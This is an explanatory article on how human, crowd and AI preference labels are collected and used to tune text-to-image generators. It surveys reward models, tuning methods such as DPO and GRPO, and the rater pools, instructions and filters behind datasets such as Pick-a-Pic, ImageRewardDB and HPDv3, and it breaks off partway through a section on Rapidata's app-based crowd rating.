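# Preference data for text-to-image models: how human annotators, crowds and AI labels shape what the model learns

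## How preference labels train an image generator

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces an image from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further on judgements about which of several generated images is better. This is called preference tuning. A preference pair records one such judgement as two images for the same prompt and a label for the preferred one.

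The labels come from four kinds of source. Paid annotators are recruited, trained and screened by a company to label images under written guidelines. App users label images they asked for themselves, as a by-product of using an image tool. A crowd rating combines many short judgements from a large, lightly screened pool of people, such as the visitors to a public voting site. An AI judge is a multimodal language model (one that takes in images as well as text) that scores or compares images in place of a person. Whether the choice of source changes what the generator produces depends partly on how the labels are used to train it.

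### What ordinary training leaves out

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen small steps. To train a flow-matching model, developers take a real image x₀ and some random noise ε and blend them:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend, the caption and t, and predicts the direction from image to noise, ε − x₀. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction. Once trained, the network generates a new image by starting at pure noise and stepping backwards along the predicted direction.

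This loss favours a network that reproduces the spread of its training images, including dull and badly composed ones. It doesn't measure whether anyone likes the generated images. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a generator from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists compositional harmony, texture, prompt faithfulness and stylistic coherence among the qualities that this kind of training does not directly capture. Preference labels are meant to supply that information.

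### From one pair to a reward model

In *ImageReward*, an early project, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data-labelling company and gave them prompts written by real users, with four to nine images for each. The annotators first flagged any problem with the prompt, then rated each image for its match to the text, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and finally ranked the images from best to worst. A quality inspector checked their work. When one image ranked above another, the pair entered the dataset with the higher-ranked image as the winner. A ranking of nine images without ties yields 36 pairs.

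The next step turns these pairs into a scoring function. A reward model is a network that takes an image and its prompt and returns a single number, r. The usual link between such numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A score gap of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. (The Elo ratings that rank generators on public voting sites follow the same curve in other units: a gap of 1 here is about 174 Elo points.)

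To train the reward model, developers minimise this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the label is A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the label is B. The gradient with respect to the score gap is also about 2.7 times as large when the label is B (0.73 versus 0.27), so the model changes more when a label contradicts its prediction.

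The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two images' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every image for a prompt would not change any prediction, so the labels provide no absolute standard of quality. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* that one image is still labelled the winner when both have visible flaws, and that the supervision can be only as good as the generators that made the images. Bradley-Terry scores also cannot distinguish a mild shared preference from a divided group. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1, whether all 100 leaned slightly towards A or the group was split between people with firm and opposite tastes.

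The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which it picks the image that people picked. Guessing gets 50%. On 6,399 test comparisons, ImageReward reached 65.1%, against 54.8% for CLIP, an older network that measures how well an image matches a text. A perfect score is impossible when raters disagree with one another. Xu and colleagues took the ImageReward test pairs from those of their annotators who agreed more often with the researchers, so high accuracy on this test means a good match to those annotators' preferences, but may not mean a good match to other people's.

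### How the signal reaches the generator

*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) describes reward maximisation as the most common formulation of preference tuning. An external reward model scores the finished image, and training changes the generator to raise that score. Several methods do this, and another works without a separate reward model.

The most direct way to train the generator is to backpropagate through the reward model. Because the reward model is a neural network, one can calculate how each part of an image should change to raise the score, then carry the calculation back through the generator's steps to its weights. ImageReward did this with an algorithm called ReFL. It runs the generator without tracking gradients up to a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40, predicts the final image from there, scores that image and updates the generator.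 The step is chosen this late because scores for images predicted before step 15 were uniformly low, and scores separated good outcomes from bad ones only after about step 30.

Sending the gradient back through every step would be more faithful, but *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails in practice. Storing the intermediate results of every step takes too much memory for a large model. The gradient is also multiplied by another matrix at each step, so it can grow or shrink exponentially. The paper's method, FlowBP, runs the generator once without gradients, saves the path, and recomputes only a few chosen steps with gradients. The gradient is then multiplied by at most one of those matrices.

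Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on the preference pairs. It starts from the idea, set out in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), that a tuned generator already defines an implicit reward. That reward is proportional to the log of a ratio: the probability that the tuned generator produces an image, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the original produces it. The reward also includes a term that is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula.

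A diffusion model has no practical way to compute the probability of a finished image, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising error as a stand-in. Add noise to the winning image W and the losing image L, and have the model predict the noise. Write e(W) and e(L) for its squared errors, and e₀(W) and e₀(L) for the errors of the frozen copy. The objective, which Chen and colleagues also use in their own training, is then the average over pairs, noise levels and noise samples of:

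loss = −log σ( −βT · { [e(W) − e₀(W)] − [e(L) − e₀(L)] } )

T is the number of diffusion steps, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss trains the model to improve on the frozen copy more at denoising the winner than at denoising the loser. At the start of training, the model and the copy are identical, so the expression in braces is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss can fall because the model gets better at denoising winners or because it gets worse at denoising losers, and the formula alone does not determine which.

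Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that came from language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow-matching generators. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and a reward model scores each of them. Every image then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far one update can go. This only works if the images in a group vary, but a flow-matching generator is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. It also adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty from a run that used PickScore,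 a reward model trained on app users' choices, image quality did not suffer but visual diversity fell sharply.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify tiny differences in reward. Four images with rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Four images with rewards of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 get exactly the same advantages, although the reward model barely separates them. According to *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that these magnified differences create illusory advantages, which the generator then exploits. The Pref-GRPO variant replaces each image's single score with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins within its group.

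GRPO needs only a score for each image, not a gradient from whatever produced the score. The score can come from a reward model trained on human votes, an AI judge, or a program that checks the spelling on a sign. This is one reason AI labels have entered image training so easily.

The last route leaves the generator's weights alone. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, short for reward-based noise optimisation, adjust the random noise from which a single image starts. Each iteration applies the update

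ε ← ε + η · ∇[ K(ε) + Σ λᵢRᵢ(image, prompt) ]

where η is the step size, the Rᵢ are reward models with weights λᵢ, and K keeps the noise close to what the generator normally receives. The method uses generators that produce an image in one step, which avoids the long chain of gradients. Up to 50 iterations take 20 to 50 seconds per image. The authors combine several reward models because optimising for a single one invites reward hacking, in which the score rises while the image gets worse by any sensible standard.

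ReNO is also useful for studying reward models. Because the generator is frozen, comparing an image before and after optimisation shows which changes raise a given reward model's score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ReNO this way to audit reward models for demographic bias. The results depend on the generator as well as the reward model, because the generator limits which changes are possible.

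### Methods in use in 2026

ReFL, the original Diffusion-DPO and ReNO date from 2023 and 2024 and now serve mainly as baselines, components and research tools. Much of the field has moved to the GRPO family. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on Flow-GRPO, across images, video, speech and other media. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), another online method, also contrasts good and bad generations, but it trains with the ordinary denoising loss and so needs no noisy sampler. The paper reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO.

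The Qwen generators illustrate the shift from DPO towards GRPO. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using DPO for the larger-scale stage and GRPO for small, fine-grained refinement. Xu and colleagues at Qwen built the 2026 version's pipeline around GRPO, with separate reward models for prompt alignment, aesthetics and portraits. They normalise each reward within the group of images for a prompt before adding the rewards together, so that none dominates merely because its scale is wider. DPO is still used where simplicity matters, and researchers are still developing backpropagation methods such as FlowBP.

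Reward models trained on votes are now seldom used alone. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where visitors choose between anonymous images. They then used it with DiffusionNFT to tune FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator with downloadable weights. When the preference score was the only reward, it kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. To fix this, the team added checklists of yes-or-no questions about each prompt, which an AI judge answers during training. The tuned model still sometimes put garbled lettering into pictures that called for no text, or made a nearly photographic image when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. The team therefore had the same judge check for such faults and cancel the preference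 reward when it finds one. Because the final generator learned from both a crowd and an AI judge, it is hard to tell which of them a particular trait came from.

### Why the effect of the source is hard to isolate

Datasets with different labellers nearly always differ in other ways too. App users write their own prompts and know what they had in mind, while paid annotators usually have only the text of prompts that someone else wrote and a research team selected. A difference between the two kinds of dataset could therefore come from the labellers themselves, the subjects of the images, or how much the labellers knew about what the prompt's writer wanted.

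The image generators matter just as much, because a label can only express a preference among the images shown. If half the images have mangled hands, the model will mostly learn anatomy from the votes. As generators improve, labels collected under the same instructions reflect different qualities. Annotators for Xu and colleagues at Qwen compared pairs by a strict order of priorities, with consistency with the text first, then structural distortion, texture, and aesthetic appeal. Most images from strong generators pass the first two tests, so annotators usually have to decide on texture and appeal.

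Labels also depend on what annotators are asked. HPDv2, a widely used dataset of human rankings, prioritizes image quality over the match to the text, according to Abdel Magid and colleagues, while the Qwen instructions put the text first. Two groups with identical tastes could therefore give opposite labels to a beautiful picture that omits half the prompt.

Whether annotators rate images or choose between them may also matter. The Qwen team trained one reward model on ratings from 1 to 5 and another on pairwise choices, with images from a common pool of generators, and used each to tune a generator. They judged the images from the ratings-based version to be better and adopted ratings for the final system. They attribute the difference to absolute scores carrying more information. But the raters in the two conditions also used different criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect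 of the format, and the team presents sample images without a measured preference rate.

Chang and colleagues give firmer evidence on this point. They used the same AI judge as the GRPO reward throughout and changed only how they asked it to choose. When they asked about two images at a time, in both orders, the trained generator's win rate over the base model was 11.4 percentage points higher than when they asked about the whole group in one message, as scored by a separate reward model. Researchers who compare human and AI labels but also change the format could easily mistake an effect of this size for an effect of the label source.

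The rule for combining votes can also change the reward model's training target. Suppose ten people judge a pair and seven choose A. If all ten votes are kept, the best-fitting score gap is log(7/3), about 0.85, which is a mild preference for A. A majority rule reduces the votes to a single label for A. The loss on that label keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so the pair by itself sets no limit on the gap and pushes the model towards certainty that A is preferred. Crowd datasets often have several votes to combine, whereas a paid annotator's ranking may be the only judgement of its pair, so this difference tends to depend on where the labels come from.

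The choice of training method can change the outcome. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compared DPO and GRPO using the same training data and reward models. DPO did better by an average of 11.53% on the benchmark that matched its training, while GRPO generalized better to a different benchmark.

A clean test would therefore ask two groups of labellers the same question about the same images and prompts, combine each group's answers by the same rule, and train one generator on each group's labels, using the same method and the same number of labels. Most available comparisons hold only some of these factors constant. For example, Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev using the same recipe with two reward models, their own Arena model and PickScore. The table shows the share of comparisons each tuned generator won against the untuned one, according to two AI judges.

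| Rewards in training | AI judge | Arena votes | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference score alone | GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference score plus checklists | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Preference score plus checklists | GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 61.1% |

With Gemini as the judge, the Arena votes look like the better source of labels, while with GPT-5.4 the app users' choices do. Neither result is much evidence about which group of people gives better labels, because the two reward models also differ in their prompts, the generators behind their images, the size of their datasets and their underlying networks (a 27-billion-parameter multimodal model for Arena, a much smaller CLIP model for PickScore). Each figure also comes from a single training run. The number of labels alone can change the result by more than the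 gap between Arena and PickScore, which was six points with Gemini as the judge. In the same setting, an Arena reward model trained on about 10,000 pairs led to a win rate of 53.7%, and one trained on the full set led to 64.2%.

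## What the dataset papers record about their human raters

PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS (Human Preference Score) series of reward models were all trained on a small number of datasets of human judgements. The papers behind seven such datasets are the main public record of who the judges were, what they were asked, and which of their answers were discarded. App users supplied the labels in HPD v1 and Pick-a-Pic, and paid annotators supplied those in ImageRewardDB, HPDv2, MHP and RichHF-18K. HPDv3, from 2025, combines labels from both groups.

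### Choices logged from app users

The preferences in HPD v1 come from Discord users who were not asked to label anything. For *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded chat history from Stable Foundation, a public Discord server where a bot generated images with Stable Diffusion. A user sent the bot a prompt and received several images, usually four. To get refined versions of one, the user sent it back with the same prompt. The researchers found these messages automatically by their fixed format and recorded the returned image as preferred and the others as rejected.

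The dataset contains 25,205 choices by 2,659 users, collected over about seven weeks starting in December 2022. Each choice shows which image a user thought was worth refining. This is close to a preference, but a user might well choose a rough image with the right composition over a cleaner one. Wu and colleagues warn that the data represent the taste of a small part of the world's population and may lean towards people active on the server where the data were collected. Many of the prompts also came from experienced users who knew which words worked well with Stable Diffusion.

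For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app for generating images and promoted it on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users agreed to let the researchers publish their prompts and choices under anonymous identifiers. The app shows two images for the user's own prompt, and the user picks the better one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the loser, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt.

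Users get no criteria for choosing. Kirstain and colleagues argue that hired workers, who have only the text of the prompt, can't replace these users. Outsiders who tried to guess the users' choices scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing (the metric gives partial credit for ties). The paper calls these outsiders human experts, but according to a footnote they were the authors' friends and colleagues.

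Because the winner stays on screen, one image can win several pairs in a row, and a persistent user can produce a long run of pairs from one prompt. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced HPDv2, reports that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples had a prompt that appeared more than 50 times, though those prompts made up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues corrected for this by giving examples with common prompts less weight when they trained PickScore. Training on the raw pairs without a similar correction gives this small set of prompts about a third of the total weight.

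The version that Kirstain and colleagues used in their experiments had 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users, or about 133 per user, compared with about nine in HPD v1. A later version has 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

Pick-a-Pic's user identifiers also make it possible to study individual preferences, which needs each person's choices to be kept separate. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) grouped the choices by user, then trained and tested personalised reward models on the 631 users with the most pairs.

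### What the users brought with them

Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, and some wanted sexual images. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts that contained phrases from a list, banned users who generated sexual content, and filtered the prompts and the banned users' data again before release. They acknowledge that sexual content remained and could bias the data. A phrase list misses prompts that avoid the listed words and innocuous prompts that happen to produce sexual images.

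In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Liang, He and colleagues at Google built RichHF-18K from Pick-a-Pic images and gave annotators a flag for inappropriate material such as nudity. They removed the flagged images, about 300 of the 16,000 in the training set, or 2%. The share in Pick-a-Pic as a whole may differ, because the team had chosen mostly photorealistic images, balanced the subjects and dropped very short and very long prompts.

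Concept2Concept, an audit of text-to-image models and prompt datasets, found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. The material had remained in the dataset despite the phrase list, the bans and the second round of filtering. A team that trains on the released pairs without further checks could reward a generator for producing such images.

A Pick-a-Pic user who asked for nudity can prefer an image because it is explicit. ImageRewardDB's hired annotators may give the same image the opposite label, because they were instructed to count harmful content, including pornography, against an image. HPDv2's annotators would rarely have seen such an image, because Wu and colleagues screened the prompts with a classifier and then with the stricter safety checker of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2.

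App users also influenced the datasets that paid annotators labelled. ImageRewardDB took its prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a large public collection, and HPDv2 took most of its prompts from there too. DiffusionDB and HPD v1 both came from the Stable Foundation server. So the paid annotators were largely judging images generated from the same online community's prompts, which covered a narrow range of subjects. People were the main subject of 3,360 of ImageRewardDB's 8,878 prompts. Liang and colleagues similarly complained that people, dogs and cats predominate in Pick-a-Pic.

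### Hired annotators and their rulebooks

For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues wanted consistent standards, which they thought online clicks could not provide. They picked 10,000 varied prompts from the 1.8 million in DiffusionDB and wrote a long guide to judging the images. Candidates studied the guide and took a test, and the team rejected those whose answers agreed too little with the researchers and with the other annotators. Of those hired, 95.8% had at least a college-level education. The paper calls the resulting 136,892 comparisons expert comparisons, with the expertise consisting of this training and testing.

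The guide ranks the criteria for cases where they conflict. For most tasks, "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment". Fidelity means that things have the right form, such as a unicorn with one horn or Spider-Man with two legs. The exception is an image that matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse in the other respects. Nudity is acceptable if the prompt calls for an artwork, but counts as a violation if the image shows real people. Whoever asked the question that prompted this rule wrote that nudity is generally considered inappropriate, "especially in the Chinese cultural environment".

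That remark is one of several signs of where the annotators were. They saw the English prompts alongside machine-translated Chinese versions. Under the guide, they were supposed to search online for unfamiliar words, but they could leave part of a prompt unexplained if this didn't affect the score. Many of the prompts named Western artists, so some annotators probably judged an artist's style soon after looking up the name, or without knowing the style at all.

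Annotators ranked images by dragging them into five slots that held at most two images each, so a set of nine images always had at least four ties and gave at most 32 usable pairs out of 36. The software also rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's earlier scores. Only one annotator judged each prompt. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that several annotators per prompt might give more consistent labels.

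For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". An image with better looks and visual fidelity should win even if its rival is closer to the prompt. When two images are about equally attractive, the one closer to the prompt should win. In one worked example, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and the guide ranks a well-drawn cat with elf ears above a blurred, badly formed image.

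The annotators were 50 labellers and seven checkers, all contractors. Before hiring them, the team had candidates rank 300 groups of images and compared their top choices with the checkers'. Candidates with poor results could still be hired if they explained their decisions well, and 61% of applicants were hired. This screening was looser than ImageRewardDB's and left more room for personal taste. A table in the paper lists the annotators as experts, but the text describes them as "average annotators rather than experts in the field".

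HPDv2 has 798,090 comparisons, more than the Pick-a-Pic version used to train PickScore, but they come from far fewer people. The training portion has 107,515 prompts with four images each. One labeller ranked the images for each prompt, which gives six comparisons per prompt. With 50 labellers, that averages more than 2,000 rankings each. In the test portion, each of the 400 groups of images has ten annotators. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the biases of such a small group of labellers may carry over into the data.

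Wu and colleagues also changed the prompts. About 15% of those in DiffusionDB name Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, and 28.5% mention ArtStation, a site where artists show their work. They thought such words were unfair to generators that hadn't been trained on them, and worried that contradictory style words would confuse annotators. They had ChatGPT remove words about image quality, lighting, artists and websites, and restate each prompt in a sentence. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, in high fantasy style, after two named artists. ChatGPT changed this to "a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis". Another prompt asked for a Star Wars portrait of Robert Redford, but the new version doesn't mention him.

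The generators used the rewritten prompts, so the annotators did not have to judge images against words that had been removed. But the labels therefore contain less information about how well a generator follows a request for a particular style, which was a large part of what the original users wanted. Wu and colleagues note that ChatGPT could have introduced its own biases, although they found no such pattern.

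### Asking about one quality at a time

A single label can't show whether an image won because it was prettier or because it followed the prompt. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the MHP dataset, for which annotators at a crowdsourcing operation scored both images in a pair from 1 to 5 on four scales. Aesthetics covers composition, light, colour and atmosphere. Detail quality covers texture, blur and distorted hands or faces. Semantic alignment covers whether the image has the right objects, in the right number and place. The fourth scale is an overall judgement, which can include personal preference. The researchers then reduced each pair of scores to a win, a loss or a tie, so an image can win on aesthetics and lose on alignment.

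The 918,315 pairs come from 198 people, including 28 inspectors. The team started with 210 and disqualified anyone whose trial answers differed too much from the majority's. This catches people who click at random, but it can also exclude careful people with unusual taste. Three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers. After removing incoherent prompts, the team had 52,057 left. It then used GPT-4 to write more for the rarer subjects, bringing the total to 66,389, so more than a fifth of the prompts came from GPT-4 rather than from people who wanted the images.

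RichHF-18K is much smaller and more detailed. Liang and colleagues trained 27 annotators and had three of them examine each of about 18,000 images. The annotators marked the places where something looked wrong, clicked on the words of the prompt that the image had missed, and then scored plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. The work took about 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per annotator for each image.

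Liang and colleagues thought their annotators marked too many faults on faces and hands, both because generators made more mistakes there and because people naturally look at them. They kept giving the annotators feedback to make them less picky about those areas. This probably made the labels more even across the image, but it also moved them away from what an ordinary viewer would notice first. A team that wants to predict ordinary viewers' reactions might have preferred not to give this feedback.

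Because the images came from Pick-a-Pic, Liang and colleagues could compare their annotators' scores with those of PickScore, a model trained on the app users' choices. The correlation was 0.01 for plausibility, 0.35 for match to the prompt and 0.20 for overall quality. These figures are low partly because PickScore was trained to compare images for the same prompt, while this test also compares scores between prompts. But that problem affects all the scales, and plausibility is still far lower than the others. The app users probably weren't choosing mainly on anatomy and physical plausibility. They may have had little opportunity to, since Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of Pick-a-Pic's images were free of faults in these areas.

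### The gate and the filter in HPDv3

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons drawn from three sources. The first is images that newer generators made from the HPDv2 prompts. The second is photographs from the internet, along with images generated from AI-written captions of those photographs. The third is images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, along with its users' selections on Discord. Hired annotators judged the first two groups, while the dataset includes the Midjourney users' selections unchanged.

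For HPDv3, the researchers kept only the photographs that scored in the top 10% of their category on a model that predicts aesthetic appeal, which left 57,759. HPDv2 had used ordinary snapshots from COCO, a standard research collection. The photographs that win in HPDv3 are often polished, so the labels may reward professional photography as much as realism.

The supplement to *HPSv3* reports that 88.95% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and that the largest group, at 38.65%, was between 21 and 30. Women made up 56.13%. The annotators included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. *HPSv3* presents this profile as an advantage, on the grounds that such a group knows current trends and captures "the preferences of fashion-conscious consumers". That may suit a company that sells to those consumers, but it is a weaker basis for a general measure of human preference.

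Annotators had to pass a test based on 600 pairs that 20 professional artists had judged. Each candidate saw 20 of these pairs, chosen at random, and had to match the artists' answer on at least 16 (80%). Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing, so the test is good at screening out people who don't try. It also favors people who share the artists' taste. Someone who agrees with the artists on 80% of all such pairs passes about 63% of the time, and someone who agrees on 70% passes about 24% of the time. The artists themselves reached what Ma and colleagues call an 80% convergence rate. If this means that a typical artist agreed with the group on 80% of pairs, more than a third of the artists would fail the test.

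Between nine and 19 annotators then judged each pair. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, to "not only consider the text and image correlation", and to choose the image they preferred. According to both the main paper and the supplement, only pairs with a confidence level above 95% went into training, but both also mention a 90% agreement threshold. The main paper also gives an average convergence of 76.5%, which is consistent with either threshold only if it was measured before filtering or in some other way.

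Confidence is evidently not the same as the share of votes. In one example from the supplement, eight of nine annotators agreed (88.9%), but the pair got a confidence score of 0.98. The authors don't explain the formula. The examples also, puzzlingly, describe annotators as having correctly or incorrectly identified an image as synthetic, which is a different task from choosing the image they prefer. Annotators took an average of 9.56 seconds to answer for one pair and 5.74 seconds for the other, and the quickest answer took less than a second.

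Ma and colleagues have a reasonable case for filtering. People make mistakes and contradict one another, and a reward model trained as if every label were certain will learn the mistakes along with the preferences. Asking many people and keeping only the clear results reduces this noise. Ma and colleagues also trained their reward model to estimate how uncertain each score is, to deal with the errors that remain.

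To support the dataset, the researchers trained the same network on each of HPDv2, ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic and their own training set. Theirs gave the highest accuracy on the test sets of all four datasets, including 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's, compared with 70.6% for the network trained on Pick-a-Pic alone. But their training set of about 1.5 million pairs includes 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageRewardDB and 250,000 from HPDv2, so the improvement could come from size and variety rather than the filter. The paper reports no comparison of training with and without the discarded pairs, which would test the filter directly.

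The experiment is more informative about the three older datasets. Among the networks trained on just one of them, the highest scorer on each dataset's test set was the network trained on that dataset. Its lead was 6.2 percentage points for Pick-a-Pic and 2.9 points for ImageRewardDB. This is what one would expect if the datasets' raters had judged by different standards, although the prompts and images also differ.

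The filter removes disagreement, whatever its cause. Suppose a pair needs eight votes out of nine to pass, as in the supplement's example. If 90% of all annotators would choose image A, the pair passes 77% of the time. That falls to 20% if 70% would choose it, and to 7% if 60% would. The reward model is therefore trained on few pairs that people disagree about, and those few are counted as clear wins.

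Careless answers and real differences in taste both cause some of this disagreement. If every woman preferred image A and every man image B, the pair would be kept about 5% of the time, and only because one sex happened to dominate the panel. Older people have even less influence. Annotators outside the 18-to-40 range make up about 11% of the total, or one or two on a typical panel. If they disagree with everyone else, either a confident majority outvotes them or the pair is dropped, and the reward model doesn't learn what they prefer.

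The team also filtered the older HPDv2 labels. According to the supplement, they trained a model on a hand-picked "golden" set, then used it to select which of HPDv2's human-labelled pairs to keep. Neither the paper nor the supplement gives the number of pairs that either filter removed, so readers can't tell whether the disputed cases were a small remainder or most of the data.

### What the papers leave out

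| Dataset | Who labelled | What they were asked | Raters per item | Recorded about the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | 2,659 Discord users | Nothing; they sent an image back for refinement | 1 | Anonymous identifiers |
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 app users (in the PickScore training data) | Which image they preferred, ties allowed | 1 | Anonymous identifiers |
| ImageRewardDB | Annotators from a labelling company | To put fidelity and harmlessness above match to the prompt, in most cases | 1, plus an inspector | Education |
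| HPDv2 | 50 labellers and 7 checkers | To put aesthetic appeal and fidelity first | 1 in training, 10 in the test set | Age, gender, education, employment |
| MHP | 170 annotators and 28 inspectors | To score aesthetics, detail, alignment and overall quality | 3 | Number of people |
| RichHF-18K | 27 trained annotators | To mark faults, then score four qualities | 3 | Number of people; all read English |
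| HPDv3 | Crowdsourced annotators; Midjourney users | Which image they preferred, all qualities considered | 9–19; 1 for Midjourney | Age, gender, occupations |

None of the seven papers gives the raters' nationalities, but three contain clues about where they lived. ImageRewardDB's annotators had Chinese translations. HPDv2's guide warns about machine translation errors, and Wu and colleagues give the raters' pay in Chinese yuan. Ma and colleagues thank a firm called Fuxi Youling Crowdsourcing for supplying the HPDv3 annotators. Most of the hired raters for these three datasets probably lived in China, but the papers don't confirm it. Pick-a-Pic and HPD v1 drew on online services with users in many countries and recorded nothing about location.

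Information on pay is just as scarce. Xu and colleagues write that ImageRewardDB's annotators earned "legal market prices", without giving an amount. A checklist in HPDv2's paper lists pay of 20 yuan an hour for annotators (about US$3 at the time) and 25 for checkers, but the datasheet at the end states that the annotators preferred not to disclose their salaries. The other papers on hired raters give no figures. Pay matters for label quality as well as fairness, because people who earn little or work under a quota have a reason to rush.

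Only HPDv2 and HPDv3 come with a breakdown by gender, and both give it only for the group as a whole. Wu and colleagues did not record which annotator made which choice in HPDv2, so no one can check whether its 32 women and 25 men ranked images differently. Pick-a-Pic and HPD v1 include identifiers that show which choices came from the same person, but no information about who that person was.

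## How large crowds and public voting sites collect ratings

HPDv2 used a hired team of 57 people and MHP used one of 198, but a crowd rating can involve more than 100,000 people, most of whom give only a few answers. Some organisers recruit them through unrelated phone apps, while others run public websites where visitors vote on images as they try out the generators.

Rapidata, a labelling company in Zurich, has described the phone-app approach in detail. The figures on speed, cost and quality come from its own staff, and the company sells this service.

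### Rating images instead of watching an advert

Rapidata's tasks reach nearly 20 million users of apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush, according to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, which draws on a press release. Users can do a short task instead of watching an advert. They get no money, which Teikari (2026), in *Rapidata vs. Prolific*, presents as an advantage because it reduces the incentive to game the system. But skipping the advert still gives them a reason to finish quickly.

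*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), a company study, used 282 prompts. Flux.1, DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 each made four images per prompt, or 4,512 images in all. Each image was paired with the 12 that the other generators made for the same prompt, which gives 96 pairs per prompt. Raters answered one of three questions about a pair: which image they preferred, which was more plausible and had fewer odd-looking things, or which better matched the caption. Each pair received 26 votes on each question. In total, 144,292 people in 145 countries cast about 2.1 million votes, or about 15 each.

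A session on preference or plausibility has up to three pairs and takes 12.5 seconds on average, so a full session leaves about four seconds per pair. A session on the caption question takes about 15 seconds. It has two pairs, the first of which is an attention check, and the prompt appears on the screen word by word. RichHF-18K's trained annotators, by contrast, spent more than three minutes on each image. Four seconds is enough to take in colour, composition and a badly deformed face, but people probably miss a sixth finger or a misspelled sign in the background. (Screened annotators can be quick too, as the HPDv3 timings showed.)

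The raters saw the prompt only when the question was about the caption, because Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen considered the prompt irrelevant to the other two questions. Raters voting on preference therefore couldn't penalize an attractive picture for showing the wrong subject, and a reward model trained on those votes alone would learn little about matching images to prompts.

Rapidata also translates the prompts into the language of each rater's phone. This lets far more people take part, but a translation can alter the prompt. Some prompts test how generators handle misspellings, such as "Tcennis rpacket" for a tennis racket. If the translation corrects the spelling, the rater judges the images against a different prompt from the one the generators received. The paper doesn't explain how the translations handled misspellings.

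### Attention checks and trust weights

In the 2024 study, anyone who answered in less than a set minimum time had to wait five seconds before continuing. The researchers also mixed in tasks with an obvious right answer and could flag or exclude people who failed them. By 2026, according to Teikari, Rapidata required new raters to start with questions whose answers it already knew, and mixed more of these questions into their later tasks.

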